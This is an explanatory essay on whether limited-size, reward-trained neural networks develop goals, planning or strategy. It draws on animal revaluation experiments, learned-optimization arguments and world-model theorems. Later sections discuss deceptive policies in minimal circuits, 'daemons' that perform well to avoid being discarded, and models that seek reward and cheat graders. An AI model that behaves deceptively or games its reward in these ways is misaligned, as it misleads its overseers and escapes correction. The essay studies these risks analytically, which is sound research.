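# Whether Size-Constrained, Reward-Trained Neural Networks Can Develop Goal-Directed Strategic Behaviour

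## The question and the terms it uses

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Reinforcement learning adjusts those numbers by trial and error. The network acts, a rule scores the result, and an algorithm changes the network so that high-scoring actions become more likely. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) credits combining the two with superhuman play in video games, mastery of chess and Go, robots that perform complex manipulations, and language models that have learned mathematical reasoning.

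A separate question is whether a finite network that receives a continuing stream of observations, acts on them and is shaped by reward can have goals. Can it come to pursue outcomes, and do so strategically, or does it only accumulate responses that happened to be rewarded? The answer matters in practice. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) warn in *Discovering Agents* that systems which pursue goals competently may behave pathologically in conditions their designers did not foresee, and may seek resources or their own preservation while pursuing those goals.

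### A network that learns from reward

A simulated agent in a small maze might receive an observation at each step, such as the distances to the surrounding walls, and have to move left, right or forward. The agent's network consists of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from other units by a set of weights, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the sum. The weights are the network's parameters. The network takes in observations and outputs a probability for each possible move. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and the parameters store this rule.

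Reward training adjusts the network's parameters. They start out random, so the agent at first moves aimlessly. When it reaches a box of cheese, the environment returns a reward, and the training algorithm changes the parameters to make the preceding moves a little more likely. After thousands of runs, the agent goes straight to the cheese. The training algorithm uses the reward, but the network usually does not receive it as an input.

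Some corridors look alike, and a network that responds only to the present observation cannot tell them apart. A recurrent network can use its earlier turns to distinguish them, because it carries an internal state, a fixed-length list of numbers, from one time step to the next. Parameters normally change only during training, but the state changes at every step, even after training, so a recurrent network with frozen parameters can still adjust to recent events.

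### Limited size and continuous input

A size constraint can limit storage, meaning the number of parameters and the length of the internal state. It can also limit computation per step. For example, a robot that must correct its balance fifty times a second has twenty milliseconds for each correction, however much memory it has. Brains also have limited wiring, because every connection takes up room and long ones take up more than short ones. Researchers sometimes imitate this limit in artificial networks by penalising long connections. A network may have plenty of one of these resources and very little of another.

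The largest language models are finite too. Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI described its Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, as the largest system whose parameters anyone can download. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has about as many parameters but uses only 104 billion at a time, under 4 percent. That model can take in at most one million tokens, or word fragments, at once, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Arguments about bounded networks apply to such models in principle, though a bound that large may exclude very little.

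"Continuous input" is also ambiguous, since it can mean real-valued input or unending input. Real-valued input, such as joint angles or the brightness of a camera's pixels, can take any value in a range, so exact situations seldom recur and a policy has to treat new observations like similar old ones. Unending input is a stream with no reset, so the history keeps growing while the internal state stays the same length. Neither sense requires time to be continuous, and Amir and colleagues treat experience as a series of discrete steps. Text is an in-between case because its tokens come from a finite list, but a long passage almost never repeats exactly.

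### Goals and habits

A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press it because past rewards have strengthened the response, so that the sight of the lever now triggers it, or because it expects food and wants it. Watching the rat does not show which explanation is right, since both predict pressing. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) makes the same point about people, whose actions may come from habit, goal-directed control or both.

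Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found a way to separate the two. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then conditioned an aversion to the lever food in one group and to the free food in the other, and let both groups press again with the lever delivering nothing. Rats with an aversion to the lever food pressed less than the other group. Because no food arrived during the test, the rats could not learn then that pressing led to food they disliked. They had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had separately learned about the food. The comparison group rules out the possibility that any aversion makes rats press less, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were comparably strong.

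This is the revaluation test, which psychologists usually call devaluation because it normally lowers the outcome's value. The experimenter changes the value of an outcome, gives no further training on the action, and checks whether behaviour changes immediately. Goal-directed behaviour does, because the animal chooses it for the outcome it expects, while a habit continues as before. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes a goal-directed rat as having associated a response with an outcome, and a habitual rat as having associated a situation with a response. A companion test keeps the outcome's value the same but changes how the outcome is obtained. In the version that *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes, food begins to arrive whether or not the animal acts, and a goal-directed animal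 then acts less.

Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, ran both kinds of test on 27 mice that pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. After the same early training, one group spent two days on the final reward schedule and the other spent seven. Before each test, a mouse had 45 minutes of free access to either the flavour it had worked for or the other one. The experimenters then divided the number of presses made after the mouse drank the flavour it had worked for by the total from both test days. A score of 0.5 means the mouse ignored the change in value, and 0 means it stopped pressing for the flavour it had just drunk. The two-day group pressed significantly less for that flavour, while the seven-day group showed no difference. Next, the experimenters delivered the drink automatically every 20 seconds but restarted the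 clock at each press, so pressing only delayed the reward. The seven-day mice kept pressing and got fewer drinks.

Repetition does not always produce a habit. Bouton reports habits after about 360 rewarded presses in one set-up and goal-directed pressing after about 1,054 in another. Much of the difference seems to come from how predictable the reward was. Rats formed a habit when they could earn food during every tone, but not when they could earn it during only half of the tones. A habit also does not erase what the animal knows. When Manusky and colleagues silenced the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region on which habits depend, mice with the longer training became sensitive to the drink's value again. A failed revaluation test therefore shows what controlled the behaviour on that occasion, but not whether the animal could have acted otherwise.

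The test can also be applied to networks. Researchers can freeze the parameters and change what an outcome is worth, but the network needs some way to detect the change. A rat does so by falling ill, whereas a network needs the information in its observations, as a signal in the maze or a sentence in a language model's prompt. Without that information, failing the test shows very little about whether the network is goal-directed. A network may also pass without being goal-directed. If it trained for a long time on mazes in which a coloured light marks the best box, it may have learned a separate response to each colour, so a convincing test needs changes that training did not cover.

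A goal in this sense also differs from a reward, which is a number that the designer chose for training. Amir and colleagues define a goal as a preference ordering over the kinds of experience an agent might have. For example, a rat prefers routes that are likely to end at food when it is hungry and at water when it is thirsty. Standard theory assumes that any goal can be expressed as a total reward to maximise, but Amir and colleagues note that recent theoretical work has questioned this assumption.

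Kenton and colleagues generalise the idea behind these tests by defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Their example is a mouse on the middle one of three icy squares. It moves the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Choosing right wins the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left wins it with probability 0.30. These two figures swap if the cheese is instead on the right with probability 0.1, or if the cheese's probabilities stay the same but the mouse slips with probability 0.75. A mouse that knows of the change and switches sides is an agent by this definition.

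### Thermostats, rats and chess players

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2025 introduction to the field, gives a thermostat's policy as an example (heater on below 70°F, off otherwise) and describes how reward training could arrive at it by trial and error. The trained policy holds a room at a target temperature and looks purposeful. Kenton and colleagues consider what happens if somebody alters the heater so that it cools. When the room drops below 70°F, the thermostat switches the device on and leaves it on as the room gets colder. The thermostat alone fails their test because it does not adapt to the change, but the thermostat and its design process together pass, because the designers would have built a different thermostat had they known. Kenton and colleagues treat reward training the same way. The training process adapts to a changed environment, but the frozen policy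 it produces generally does not. A recurrent network could be an exception because its state continues to change.

A rat can learn from reward to always turn right at a junction. Psychologists have traditionally regarded such a turn as a habit, as opposed to heading for a place, and *Place vs. Response Learning* explains how they can test this by devaluing the food. The rat is far more complicated than a thermostat, and it normally reaches the food as reliably as any other rat. But if it keeps running to food it would refuse to eat, its turn is a habit, even if it once served a purpose.

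Planning is more specific than goal-directedness. It means forming possible sequences of future actions, evaluating their consequences, and acting on the result. In a version of the simulated maze with two junctions in a row, a left turn leads to a choice between cheese (worth 5) and nothing, and a right turn leads to a choice between carrots (3) and bread (2). One agent stores the turn that has paid best at each junction. Another compares the outcomes of all four routes before it moves. Both go to the cheese. If the value of the cheese falls to 1 and both agents are told, the planner immediately switches to the carrots, while the other agent keeps turning left until enough poor runs have changed what it has stored. A rat that stops pressing a lever for food it has come to dislike is goal-directed, but it need not have planned anything, since a single remembered link between lever and food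 would be enough.

Designers can build planning into an agent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives PlaNet as an example. PlaNet uses one learned model to predict the results of a sequence of actions and another to estimate the reward, and it compares many candidate sequences before it acts. A model-free agent is given no explicit model to plan with. Neuroscientists often use "model-free" to mean habitual control itself, which can be confusing because an agent that is model-free by design may still acquire something like a model through training.

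Behaviour is strategic when it is goal-directed over many steps and, where others are involved, takes account of how they will respond. Fetching a key now for a door that comes much later is strategic even in a maze with no other agents. Kenton and colleagues note that when there are several agents, each has to consider how the others will choose in order to choose well. A chess player does this when weighing a sacrifice against the likely replies, but may play the first ten moves of a memorised opening almost by habit. If told that a draw is enough to win the tournament, the player will probably start trading pieces and avoiding risks straight away, with no new training, which amounts to passing a revaluation test. None of these terms requires consciousness, although some authors set stricter criteria for goal-directedness, including self-awareness and coherence. Others have devised numerical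 measures of it.

### Possible, likely, present

Discussions of the subject often conflate three claims. The first is that a network within given limits could act strategically, meaning that some setting of its parameters would produce such behaviour. The second is that training makes this likely, meaning that reward under stated conditions tends to produce those settings rather than a good set of habits. The third is that a particular network, with its current parameters, does act strategically.

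Ngo and colleagues give a different answer to each. They hold that a single model-free network could plan towards goals if it came to represent outcomes, predictions and plans in its parameters and activity. They expect training to push networks towards planning, because planning makes good use of limited data and helps when actions have distant consequences. They leave open how far the networks of the time already planned, though they cite early experiments that suggest some planning.

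One well-documented network that acts strategically is enough to prove that such networks are possible, but it is little evidence of how often training produces them. A persuasive argument about what training favours does not establish that a particular chatbot or robot has goals. A proof that a strategic network is possible may concern parameter settings that no training run would reach.

Mathematical theory bears mainly on possibility. So does the human brain, which is a finite network with goals but evolved and developed differently from any training run. Experiments on small networks can address likelihood, because researchers can train one design many times from different random starts and count the results. They can also test for presence by using probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity, and an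 intervention changes that activity directly to see whether behaviour changes as predicted. Tests of language models, play against opponents and reports on deployed agents bear on presence mostly through outward behaviour, and habit can produce behaviour that looks goal-directed. Reports on deployed agents also seldom include the number of occasions when nothing unusual happened. Brain encoding fits a regression from a network's activity to recorded brain activity and scores its predictions on held-out recordings. It bears on all three claims only indirectly, and crediting a match to training requires comparison with an untrained baseline, which is the same network with random parameters.

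## What limited size and continuous input imply in theory

A network with limited storage cannot keep a separate answer for every situation it might meet. If it still acts well in most of them, it must be using a rule shorter than the list of answers. Planning towards a goal is one such rule, since the same short procedure of trying out moves and comparing the results also works in situations that training never included. This is the compression argument for expecting networks to become goal-directed. Counting supports the claim that the network needs a shorter rule, but it is much less clear whether that rule will be planning.

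### Counting Sokoban positions

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto marked squares. On an open board of 8 × 8 squares, four identical boxes can occupy 64 × 63 × 62 × 61 / 24 = 635,376 different sets of squares, and the player can stand on any of the 60 remaining squares. That makes 635,376 × 60 = 38,122,560 positions. Each move is up, down, left or right, which takes 2 bits to record, so a table with one move for every position needs about 76 million bits. One Sokoban-playing network that researchers have studied has 1.29 million parameters. At 32 bits each, they hold about 41 million bits, which is too few to store the table.

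The margin is thin, though, and many of these positions don't need an entry. A box at the edge of the board can never be moved away from it, because the player would have to stand outside the board to push it. If all four marked squares lie in the inner 6 × 6 area, every position with a box at the edge is therefore lost. Without those positions the table shrinks to 58,905 × 60 = 3,534,300 entries, or about 7 million bits, which would fit easily. But the four marked squares can also be placed in 58,905 ways within that area, and a table covering all of them would take up about 416 billion bits, about ten thousand times what the network can hold. Interior walls multiply the number again. A network of this size could therefore memorise one simple board, but it has to generalise if it plays well on many.

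The figure of 76 million bits also follows from a theorem. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) proves that the best policy for a single reward carries exactly n log₂ m bits of information about its environment, where n is the number of states and m the number of actions. Swapping the effects of two actions in some state turns an environment where one policy is best into one where a different policy is best. By this symmetry, each of the mⁿ possible policies is best in an equal share of environments, so learning which one is best narrows the set of possible environments by a factor of mⁿ.

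Harwood and colleagues assume, however, that every possible environment is equally likely, and most possible environments have no pattern at all. In those, knowing what a push does in one position would not help predict what it does in the next. Sokoban's rules, by contrast, fit in a few lines, and a program that used them to try every sequence of moves would eventually find the right move in any solvable position. A perfect policy for Sokoban therefore has a short description, although it might take a very long time to run.

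None of this means a network has to plan. It could apply the rule "never push a box into an unmarked corner" in millions of positions without looking ahead. A network that weighed a few thousand such rules of thumb against one another might play quite well and need far less than 41 million bits to store them. Limited storage rules out memorising every answer, but it allows rules of thumb, planning or a mixture of the two.

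### Why search might be the shorter rule

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue for expecting search. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Planning is a search through sequences of actions. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because it does not search for ways to keep the water in.

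The main example is a network that has to output a path through one long, complicated maze. A program that finds paths through any maze is shorter than a list of every turn in this one. Training that strongly favours short descriptions might therefore produce the path-finding program, even though the network was trained on only one maze.

Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons why training might favour policies with short descriptions. The number of parameters limits how complex a function the network can represent, so selection for high scores pushes a network of fixed size towards compact policies. Designers often add to this pressure by penalising large parameters, using the same parameters in several places or leaving out connections. Even without such measures, neural networks tend to fit simple functions to their data.

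*Risks from Learned Optimization* also uses a toy model to argue that varied environments favour search. The model measures selection in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidates. Suppose training can apply P bits in total and the environment contains N kinds of situation, each needing a completely different policy. Training uses f(x) bits to build a search process that contributes x bits whenever it runs, and divides the rest equally among the N situations. Each situation then receives (P − f(x))/N + x bits.

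For instance, P might be 1,000, and each bit of search might take ten bits to build. With 5 kinds of situation, training that builds no search gives each one 200 bits, while training that puts everything into search gives each one 100. With 100 kinds of situation, training without search gives each one 10 bits, and search still gives each one 100. Search does better in the varied environment because it can start afresh in every situation, whereas training has to spread its effort over all of them. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes many questionable assumptions. For example, it assumes that the situations have nothing in common. If one rule of thumb helps in half of them, training without search does much better than the model implies.

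Hubinger and colleagues do not expect every size constraint to favour search either. Search is short to describe but slow to run, so a limit on parameters favours it and a limit on computation disfavours it. Under a tight time limit, a network does better with good rules of thumb worked out during training and stored. A recurrent network has more room for search because it can carry intermediate results from one step to the next. Training also has to build the search process through small improvements, and half a search process may be no use. Hubinger and colleagues thought stored rules of thumb were more likely for many of the networks of 2019, which took far more computation to train than to run.

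### Can the smallest circuit pursue a goal?

If a short description favours search and fast computation does not, then selecting only for fast computation might rule out goal-pursuing processes. In *Open question*, Paul Christiano (2018) framed this idea in terms of Boolean circuits, which are sets of logic gates wired together without loops. Each gate works once per answer, so the number of gates measures the total computation. Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a "daemon", a process with its own aims that solves the problem because doing so serves them. Such a process might predict well only to avoid being discarded in training.

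Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit for a task would not contain a daemon. A daemon has to work out whether predicting well serves its aims. If the answer is always yes, a smaller circuit could leave out that reasoning and simply predict. This argument is hard to prove, partly because "daemon" has no exact definition. A proof would also have to show that a smaller circuit exists for every circuit that contains a daemon, and the daemon's computation might be so scrambled that no efficient method could separate it from the rest. Christiano saw the question mainly as a way to develop better concepts, since almost all realistic training also strongly favours simplicity.

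This reasoning rules out only aims that the task does not require. A circuit that plays chess may still have to compare lines of play, however small it is.

Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argued that even the smallest circuit can go wrong, given two assumptions. A deceptive policy, in this argument, is one that performs well in training but fails harmfully elsewhere. The argument runs as follows:

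1. Assume that there is a set of tasks for which the smallest adequate circuit learns. That is, it first searches for a good policy and then runs that policy. A possible example is sorting images into categories when the labelled examples arrive as part of the input.
2. Assume that for at least one of these tasks the policy that the circuit finds is deceptive.
3. Combine all the tasks into one large task. Each run starts in one of the original tasks and never crosses into another.
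4. Doing well on the combined task is the same requirement as doing well on the set, so the same circuit is the smallest for both.
5. The smallest circuit for a single task, namely the combined one, therefore searches for policies and sometimes runs a deceptive one.

Christiano's reasoning fails here because the pressure for few gates applies to the circuit, not to the policies it finds, and the fastest method of finding a good policy does not generally find the policy that runs fastest.

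A reader pointed out in a comment on Hubinger's post that the proof does not depend on what deception is, and would still work with "plans towards a goal" in its place. The same reader noted that the converse is trivial, because a single task is also a set of tasks. Hubinger thus showed that two open questions are equivalent: whether the smallest circuit for one task can have such a property, and whether the smallest circuit for a set of tasks can. The answer still depends on whether the two assumptions are true.

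### Is search ever the cheapest method?

One objection is that the smallest circuit would never need to learn. People train networks to recognise images because they cannot write a program that does this directly, but such a program would run faster. A circuit for many tasks could check which task it faced and run the matching policy.

Hubinger replied that every additional task makes such a collection of policies larger, while a learning procedure stays the same size. If a learning procedure took a million gates and each stored policy took a thousand, the learning procedure would be smaller than the collection once there were more than a thousand tasks. One of Hubinger's examples is finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. With enough possible functions, moving downhill step by step should beat looking up the answer. The critic conceded that a table would lose if there were infinitely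 many possible inputs, but still expected a combination of good direct heuristics to win. That seems plausible when tasks resemble one another, since a heuristic for one task would often work for others.

A different objection concerns gradient descent, which trains nearly all neural networks by repeatedly adjusting every parameter slightly in the direction that improves the score. The number of parameters and the computation per step usually stay fixed throughout training, so a shorter program saves nothing, while search uses computation that could have gone into a better direct policy. Short programs can also be very slow. As an extreme example, "shuffle the list until it happens to be in order" is one of the shortest sorting programs and one of the slowest. On this view, gradient descent should usually produce a large bundle of heuristics.

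Some tasks have few regularities for heuristics to exploit. In a maze with a random layout, a network may have to search for a route, and even critics of the compression argument accept that search could develop there. Gradient descent may also favour simple behaviour without measuring program length. If more parameter settings produce simple behaviour than complicated behaviour, training that starts from random parameters will find simple behaviour more often. Researchers disagree about whether this holds for real networks. Even if it does, a network can produce simple behaviour without using the shortest program for it.

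Part of the dispute is about what counts as search. Critics tend to mean listing many candidates, scoring them and choosing the best. Some defenders mean any general procedure that takes a problem and returns a plan, even if it considers very few candidates. A network could also be goal-directed without searching in either sense. For example, it could compare the present situation with a desired one and act to reduce the difference, provided that it adjusted when the desired outcome or the effects of its actions changed.

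Performance in training cannot show whether a network searches or relies on a bundle of heuristics. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger pointed out that the two kinds of network can behave identically throughout training and differ only in new situations.

### What an unbroken stream adds

A network of any finite size cannot hold a complete table of situations and responses when its input is real-valued, because there are infinitely many possible inputs. But the rule it uses instead can be simple. A thermostat, for example, responds to every possible temperature using a single threshold.

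An agent with a long input stream also needs memory, as with the look-alike corridors in the simulated maze. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove this in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* for an agent placed in one of several environments without being told which. Suppose two of the environments share a state that any nearly optimal agent is likely to pass through, but the good actions there are different in each. An agent that does well enough in both must then reach that state with different memory contents in each environment.

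A pair of mazes shows what "well enough" means. An agent starts in a red room in one maze and a blue room in the other. After ten steps it always reaches a junction that looks the same in both. Cheese worth 1 is on the left in one maze and on the right in the other, and a wrong turn earns nothing. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1 percent, the cheese is worth about 0.90 at the start. The theorem applies to any agent that falls short of this value by less than half, or 0.45, in each maze. If the agent falls short by at most 0.09, the distributions of its memory contents in the two mazes must differ by at least 0.80, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

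Yamin and colleagues do not assume a particular form of memory, so the theorem applies to recurrent networks and other designs. But the memory can be very small. One bit is enough to record the colour of the first room, and the rule "left after red, right after blue" could be a habit.

A limited agent may also need to keep learning. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, model an agent as a program that runs inside its own environment. The environment is always larger than the agent, so the agent may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed policy. Lewandowski and colleagues propose an objective called interactivity, which favours behaviour that becomes more complex but stays predictable from the agent's past experience. Agents that stop learning fall short on this objective. In their experiments, deep nonlinear networks, the usual kind, struggled to sustain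 interactivity, while deep linear networks sustained more of it as they grew. These results do not show that every limited agent has to keep learning, because interactivity rewards continued learning and ordinary rewards often do not, as with a fixed thermostat that can control the temperature of a house for years.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2026) ranks systems by how their processing of input changes over time. A Class I system has no memory. Its response is R(t) = α(t)I(t) + ε(t), where I is the input, ε is random noise and α is a scaling factor that may drift but never depends on the input. The paper's example is a simple thermostatic switch. A Class II system has an internal state, so its response also depends on past input, but the rule for combining past and present input stays fixed.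 The paper's example is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on past voltage or current.

In a Class III system, the rule changes with the system's activity. The response is Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ, and the rule T then becomes Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ). Kagan and colleagues simulated a memristor that slowly adjusts its sensitivity to match its recent average activity. They then fed a regular wave into all three systems and plotted output against input. The switch produced no loop, the ordinary memristor retraced the same loop every cycle, and the adaptive memristor's loop gradually shifted.

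Kagan and colleagues propose that being a Class III system is necessary for agency but not sufficient. The adaptive memristor is a Class III system but has nothing like a goal.

They place recurrent networks in Class III, which seems right while the parameters are still changing. Once the parameters are frozen, though, the internal state changes but the rule for updating it does not, which matches their description of Class II. Counting the state as part of the rule, because it affects how the network responds to its next input, would also put the ordinary memristor in Class III. The classification matters because a frozen recurrent network might pass a revaluation test by using its internal state, and it would then be goal-directed even if it did not meet this condition for agency.

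### What a general agent must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves the stronger result that an agent's choices reveal an approximate model of its environment if the agent is competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals. The model gives the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state.

The method recovers it by offering the agent choices. Suppose an agent on ice moves the way it chooses with probability 0.75, like the mouse in Kenton and colleagues' example. An experimenter gives it a goal that it can meet in either of two ways: in 20 attempts, at most k moves go as chosen, or more than k do. The agent's first action commits it to one alternative. With k = 14, an optimal agent commits to "more than 14", which has a probability of 0.62. With k = 15, it commits to "at most 15", which has a probability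 of 0.59. The choice switches at k = 15, and 15/20 gives the correct value of 0.75. The experimenter needs to see only the agent's choices, not the network's internal activity.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities do not change, and that every state can be reached from every other. The agent must observe the state fully and take the goal as an input. For every goal with up to n successive subgoals, where n is more than 1, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The error in any recovered probability P is then at most √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))). For P = 0.75 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.20 when n is 11 and 0.065 when n is 101. An agent that can handle longer sequences of subgoals must therefore have a more accurate model.

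Richens and colleagues also prove that the goals must take several steps, since the choices of an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes may reveal nothing about these probabilities. Perfect competence on every goal matters less in practice. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves a version of the theorem that requires only good average performance over a set of test goals.

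*World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that where an agent is not competent, a wrong world model can account for its policy as well as the true one. The paper therefore certifies only parts of the model, mainly those around transitions critical to the agent's success.

Full observation is a serious restriction for an agent with a continuing stream of input. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this restriction for agents with δ below one half, and also allows them to act partly at random. But the goals still refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. After its opening choice, the agent can succeed by moving at random, because nothing penalises delay. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking time might make the result false. A robot that has to act quickly faces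 such a penalty.

Some evidence also comes from real-valued environments. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) describes a model-free agent that controlled a simulated robot arm and trained on only four target positions for the fingertip. The experimenters extracted a model of the arm from the agent's Q-values, which are its estimates of the total future reward for each action. They then trained a new policy inside this model, and it performed almost optimally on three tasks. Across networks of different depths and widths, agents that performed better also tended to have more accurate models. However, the experimenters did the planning, not the original agent.

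Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem shows the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A table listing the best action for every goal and every history would also satisfy the theorem, but limited size makes such a table unrealistic. With 20 states, there are 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, ways to specify ten states to visit in order. An agent could instead store the 2,000 transition probabilities (20 states × 5 actions × 20 next states) and use them to work out what to do for each goal. Limited size and general competence together therefore make a better case for planning than either does alone.

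An agent could still complete any of the 10 trillion sequences without planning. It would have to keep track of its current target and look up the best move in a table with 400 entries, one for each combination of present state and next target. It would need something more to choose between two goals by their chances of success. If somebody blocked a corridor and told the agent, it could change its route at once only if it planned, as in the maze with cheese and carrots.

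## What training on reward does and does not put into a network

An agent that plans must have a goal, but training it on reward does not guarantee that its goal is reward. The update rule uses reward to change the network's parameters, and this works even if the network never represents reward or has it as a goal.

### The policy-gradient update

Policy-gradient algorithms are a common way to train a policy on reward. Ronald Williams published the simplest of them, REINFORCE, in 1992. After each run it applies this rule:

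θ ← θ + α(R − b) ∇ log π(a | h)

Here θ stands for the parameters, and π(a | h) is the probability the policy gives to action a after the observations h. Moving the parameters along the gradient, ∇ log π(a | h), makes that action more likely. R is the total reward from the run, b is a baseline such as the average reward of recent runs, and α sets the size of the step. The algorithm adds up the gradients for all the actions in a run. It makes each of those actions a little more likely if the run brings more reward than the baseline, and a little less likely if it brings less. The difference R − b resembles a signal that dopamine neurons carry in the brain.

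A network with a single parameter, θ, illustrates the arithmetic. It moves right with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is 0.5 when θ is 0, and the gradient for moving right is 1 minus that probability. If α is 1 and the average reward so far is 0.5, moving right and earning 1 adds (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.25 to θ, which raises the probability of moving right to 0.56. Reward enters the calculation only as a multiplier, so a coin flip, a human rater and a bug in the scoring program would all change θ by 0.25 if they produced the same number.

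In *Watch a Brain Learn*, Bhatia and Banerjee (2026) train a simulated creature whose network is nearly as small, with two neurons for eyes and two that move its flippers. Three numbers set its wiring. Before each trial the algorithm changes the wiring slightly at random, and if the trial goes better than earlier ones, it shifts the wiring in the direction of that change. This method varies the wiring instead of the actions, but it also uses the score only outside the network. The creature can sense light and learns to steer towards it, but it has nowhere to store its score.

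Some networks do estimate reward. Many algorithms train an extra output to predict the reward still to come and use the prediction as the baseline b, so it only scales the updates. Agents that learn Q-values use their estimates more directly, by choosing the action with the highest Q-value. But Q-values summarise past runs, so a network that relies on them can represent expected reward and still fail the revaluation test.

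### A coin at the end of a corridor

An agent starts in the middle of a corridor, and throughout training a coin lies at the right-hand end. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 1.0. The agent can earn it by always going right or by looking for the coin and going to it. Once the agent succeeds in every run with either policy, its average reward b is also 1.0, so R − b is zero, the parameters stop changing, and further training cannot turn one policy into the other.

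The experimenter then freezes the parameters and moves the coin to the left-hand end. "Go right" now earns 0, while "get the coin" still earns 1.0.

At least two more policies fit the training runs equally well. The agent might have the right-hand end itself as its goal, or it might want reward and go to the coin because the coin pays. Three tests are enough to separate all four, provided that the agent can see the coin and any barrier and can read a sign:

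| What the agent does | Training | Coin moved to the left end | Coin on the right, but the way there starts with a detour to the left | Coin on the right, but a sign says that only the left end now pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves right out of habit | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tries to reach the right-hand end | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Tries to get the coin | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Tries to get reward | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

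Since the rewards are equal, which policy emerges depends on other things, such as the random starting parameters and how easily the network can use each feature of its input. Going right requires no vision, so it is probably easier to learn than finding a coin. There is some evidence that ease matters in language models too. Cruz, Pona and colleagues report in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* that reward training favours features that a model can extract more easily.

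Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a network keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than what the designers rewarded. The agent that tries to reach the right-hand end is a clear case, because it can find its way round a barrier but ignores a coin on the left. An agent that moves right out of habit makes the same mistake when the coin is moved, but this is not goal misgeneralisation because the agent has no goal. Goal misgeneralisation also differs from a badly designed reward, since the agent in the corridor was always rewarded for getting the coin and for nothing else.

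### The case for reward-seeking

Several researchers expect training to produce networks that pursue reward itself, a possibility Ajeya Cotra argued for in 2022 and Joe Carlsmith in 2023. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that current methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them.

One argument is that a network can score well more reliably by working out what the grader will score highly, and then doing that, than by pursuing a narrow goal such as collecting coins. Collecting coins works only where coins are rewarded, but the first strategy can work under almost any reward. Over a long training run on many kinds of task, it would keep scoring well while narrower strategies failed.

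Another argument, from *Fitness-Seekers* by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is that reward is a simple goal that requires no unnecessary reasoning. A network with a different, hidden goal would have to work out in each task that scoring well served that goal, much like the "daemon" in Christiano's question about the smallest circuit. A reward-seeker can skip that step. The same reasoning makes a family of related goals plausible, which Redwood Research calls fitness-seeking. For example, a network might aim to have its behaviour reinforced, or to be the version that a company chooses to deploy.

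The best-known reply is Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that these need not be about reward. In one of its examples, a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The network is processing rubbish and bins at the time, so the update strengthens its responses to them. Later the robot learns what the button does and could press it, but it would decide using the preferences it already has, which concern rubbish. Pressing the button would train it to press the button more often, and those preferences give it no reason to want that.

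The reply depends on the fact that a network learns only from what it tries. If the robot had pressed the button early in training, perhaps by accident, the reward would have made it more likely to press the button again. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the general point that reward evaluates only the policies and motivations that exploration reaches.

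Turner's argument shows that training a network on reward does not automatically make it want reward. It is less convincing as a prediction that networks will not want reward, because the same update would strengthen thoughts about the grader if they led to higher scores. The agent in the corridor has no such thoughts to strengthen, but a language model may well have them, since it has been trained on text about tests, graders and cheating before reward training begins. Evidence from such models is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found more reward-seeking in later stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, did not reproduce the effect in an open model, Olmo 3.

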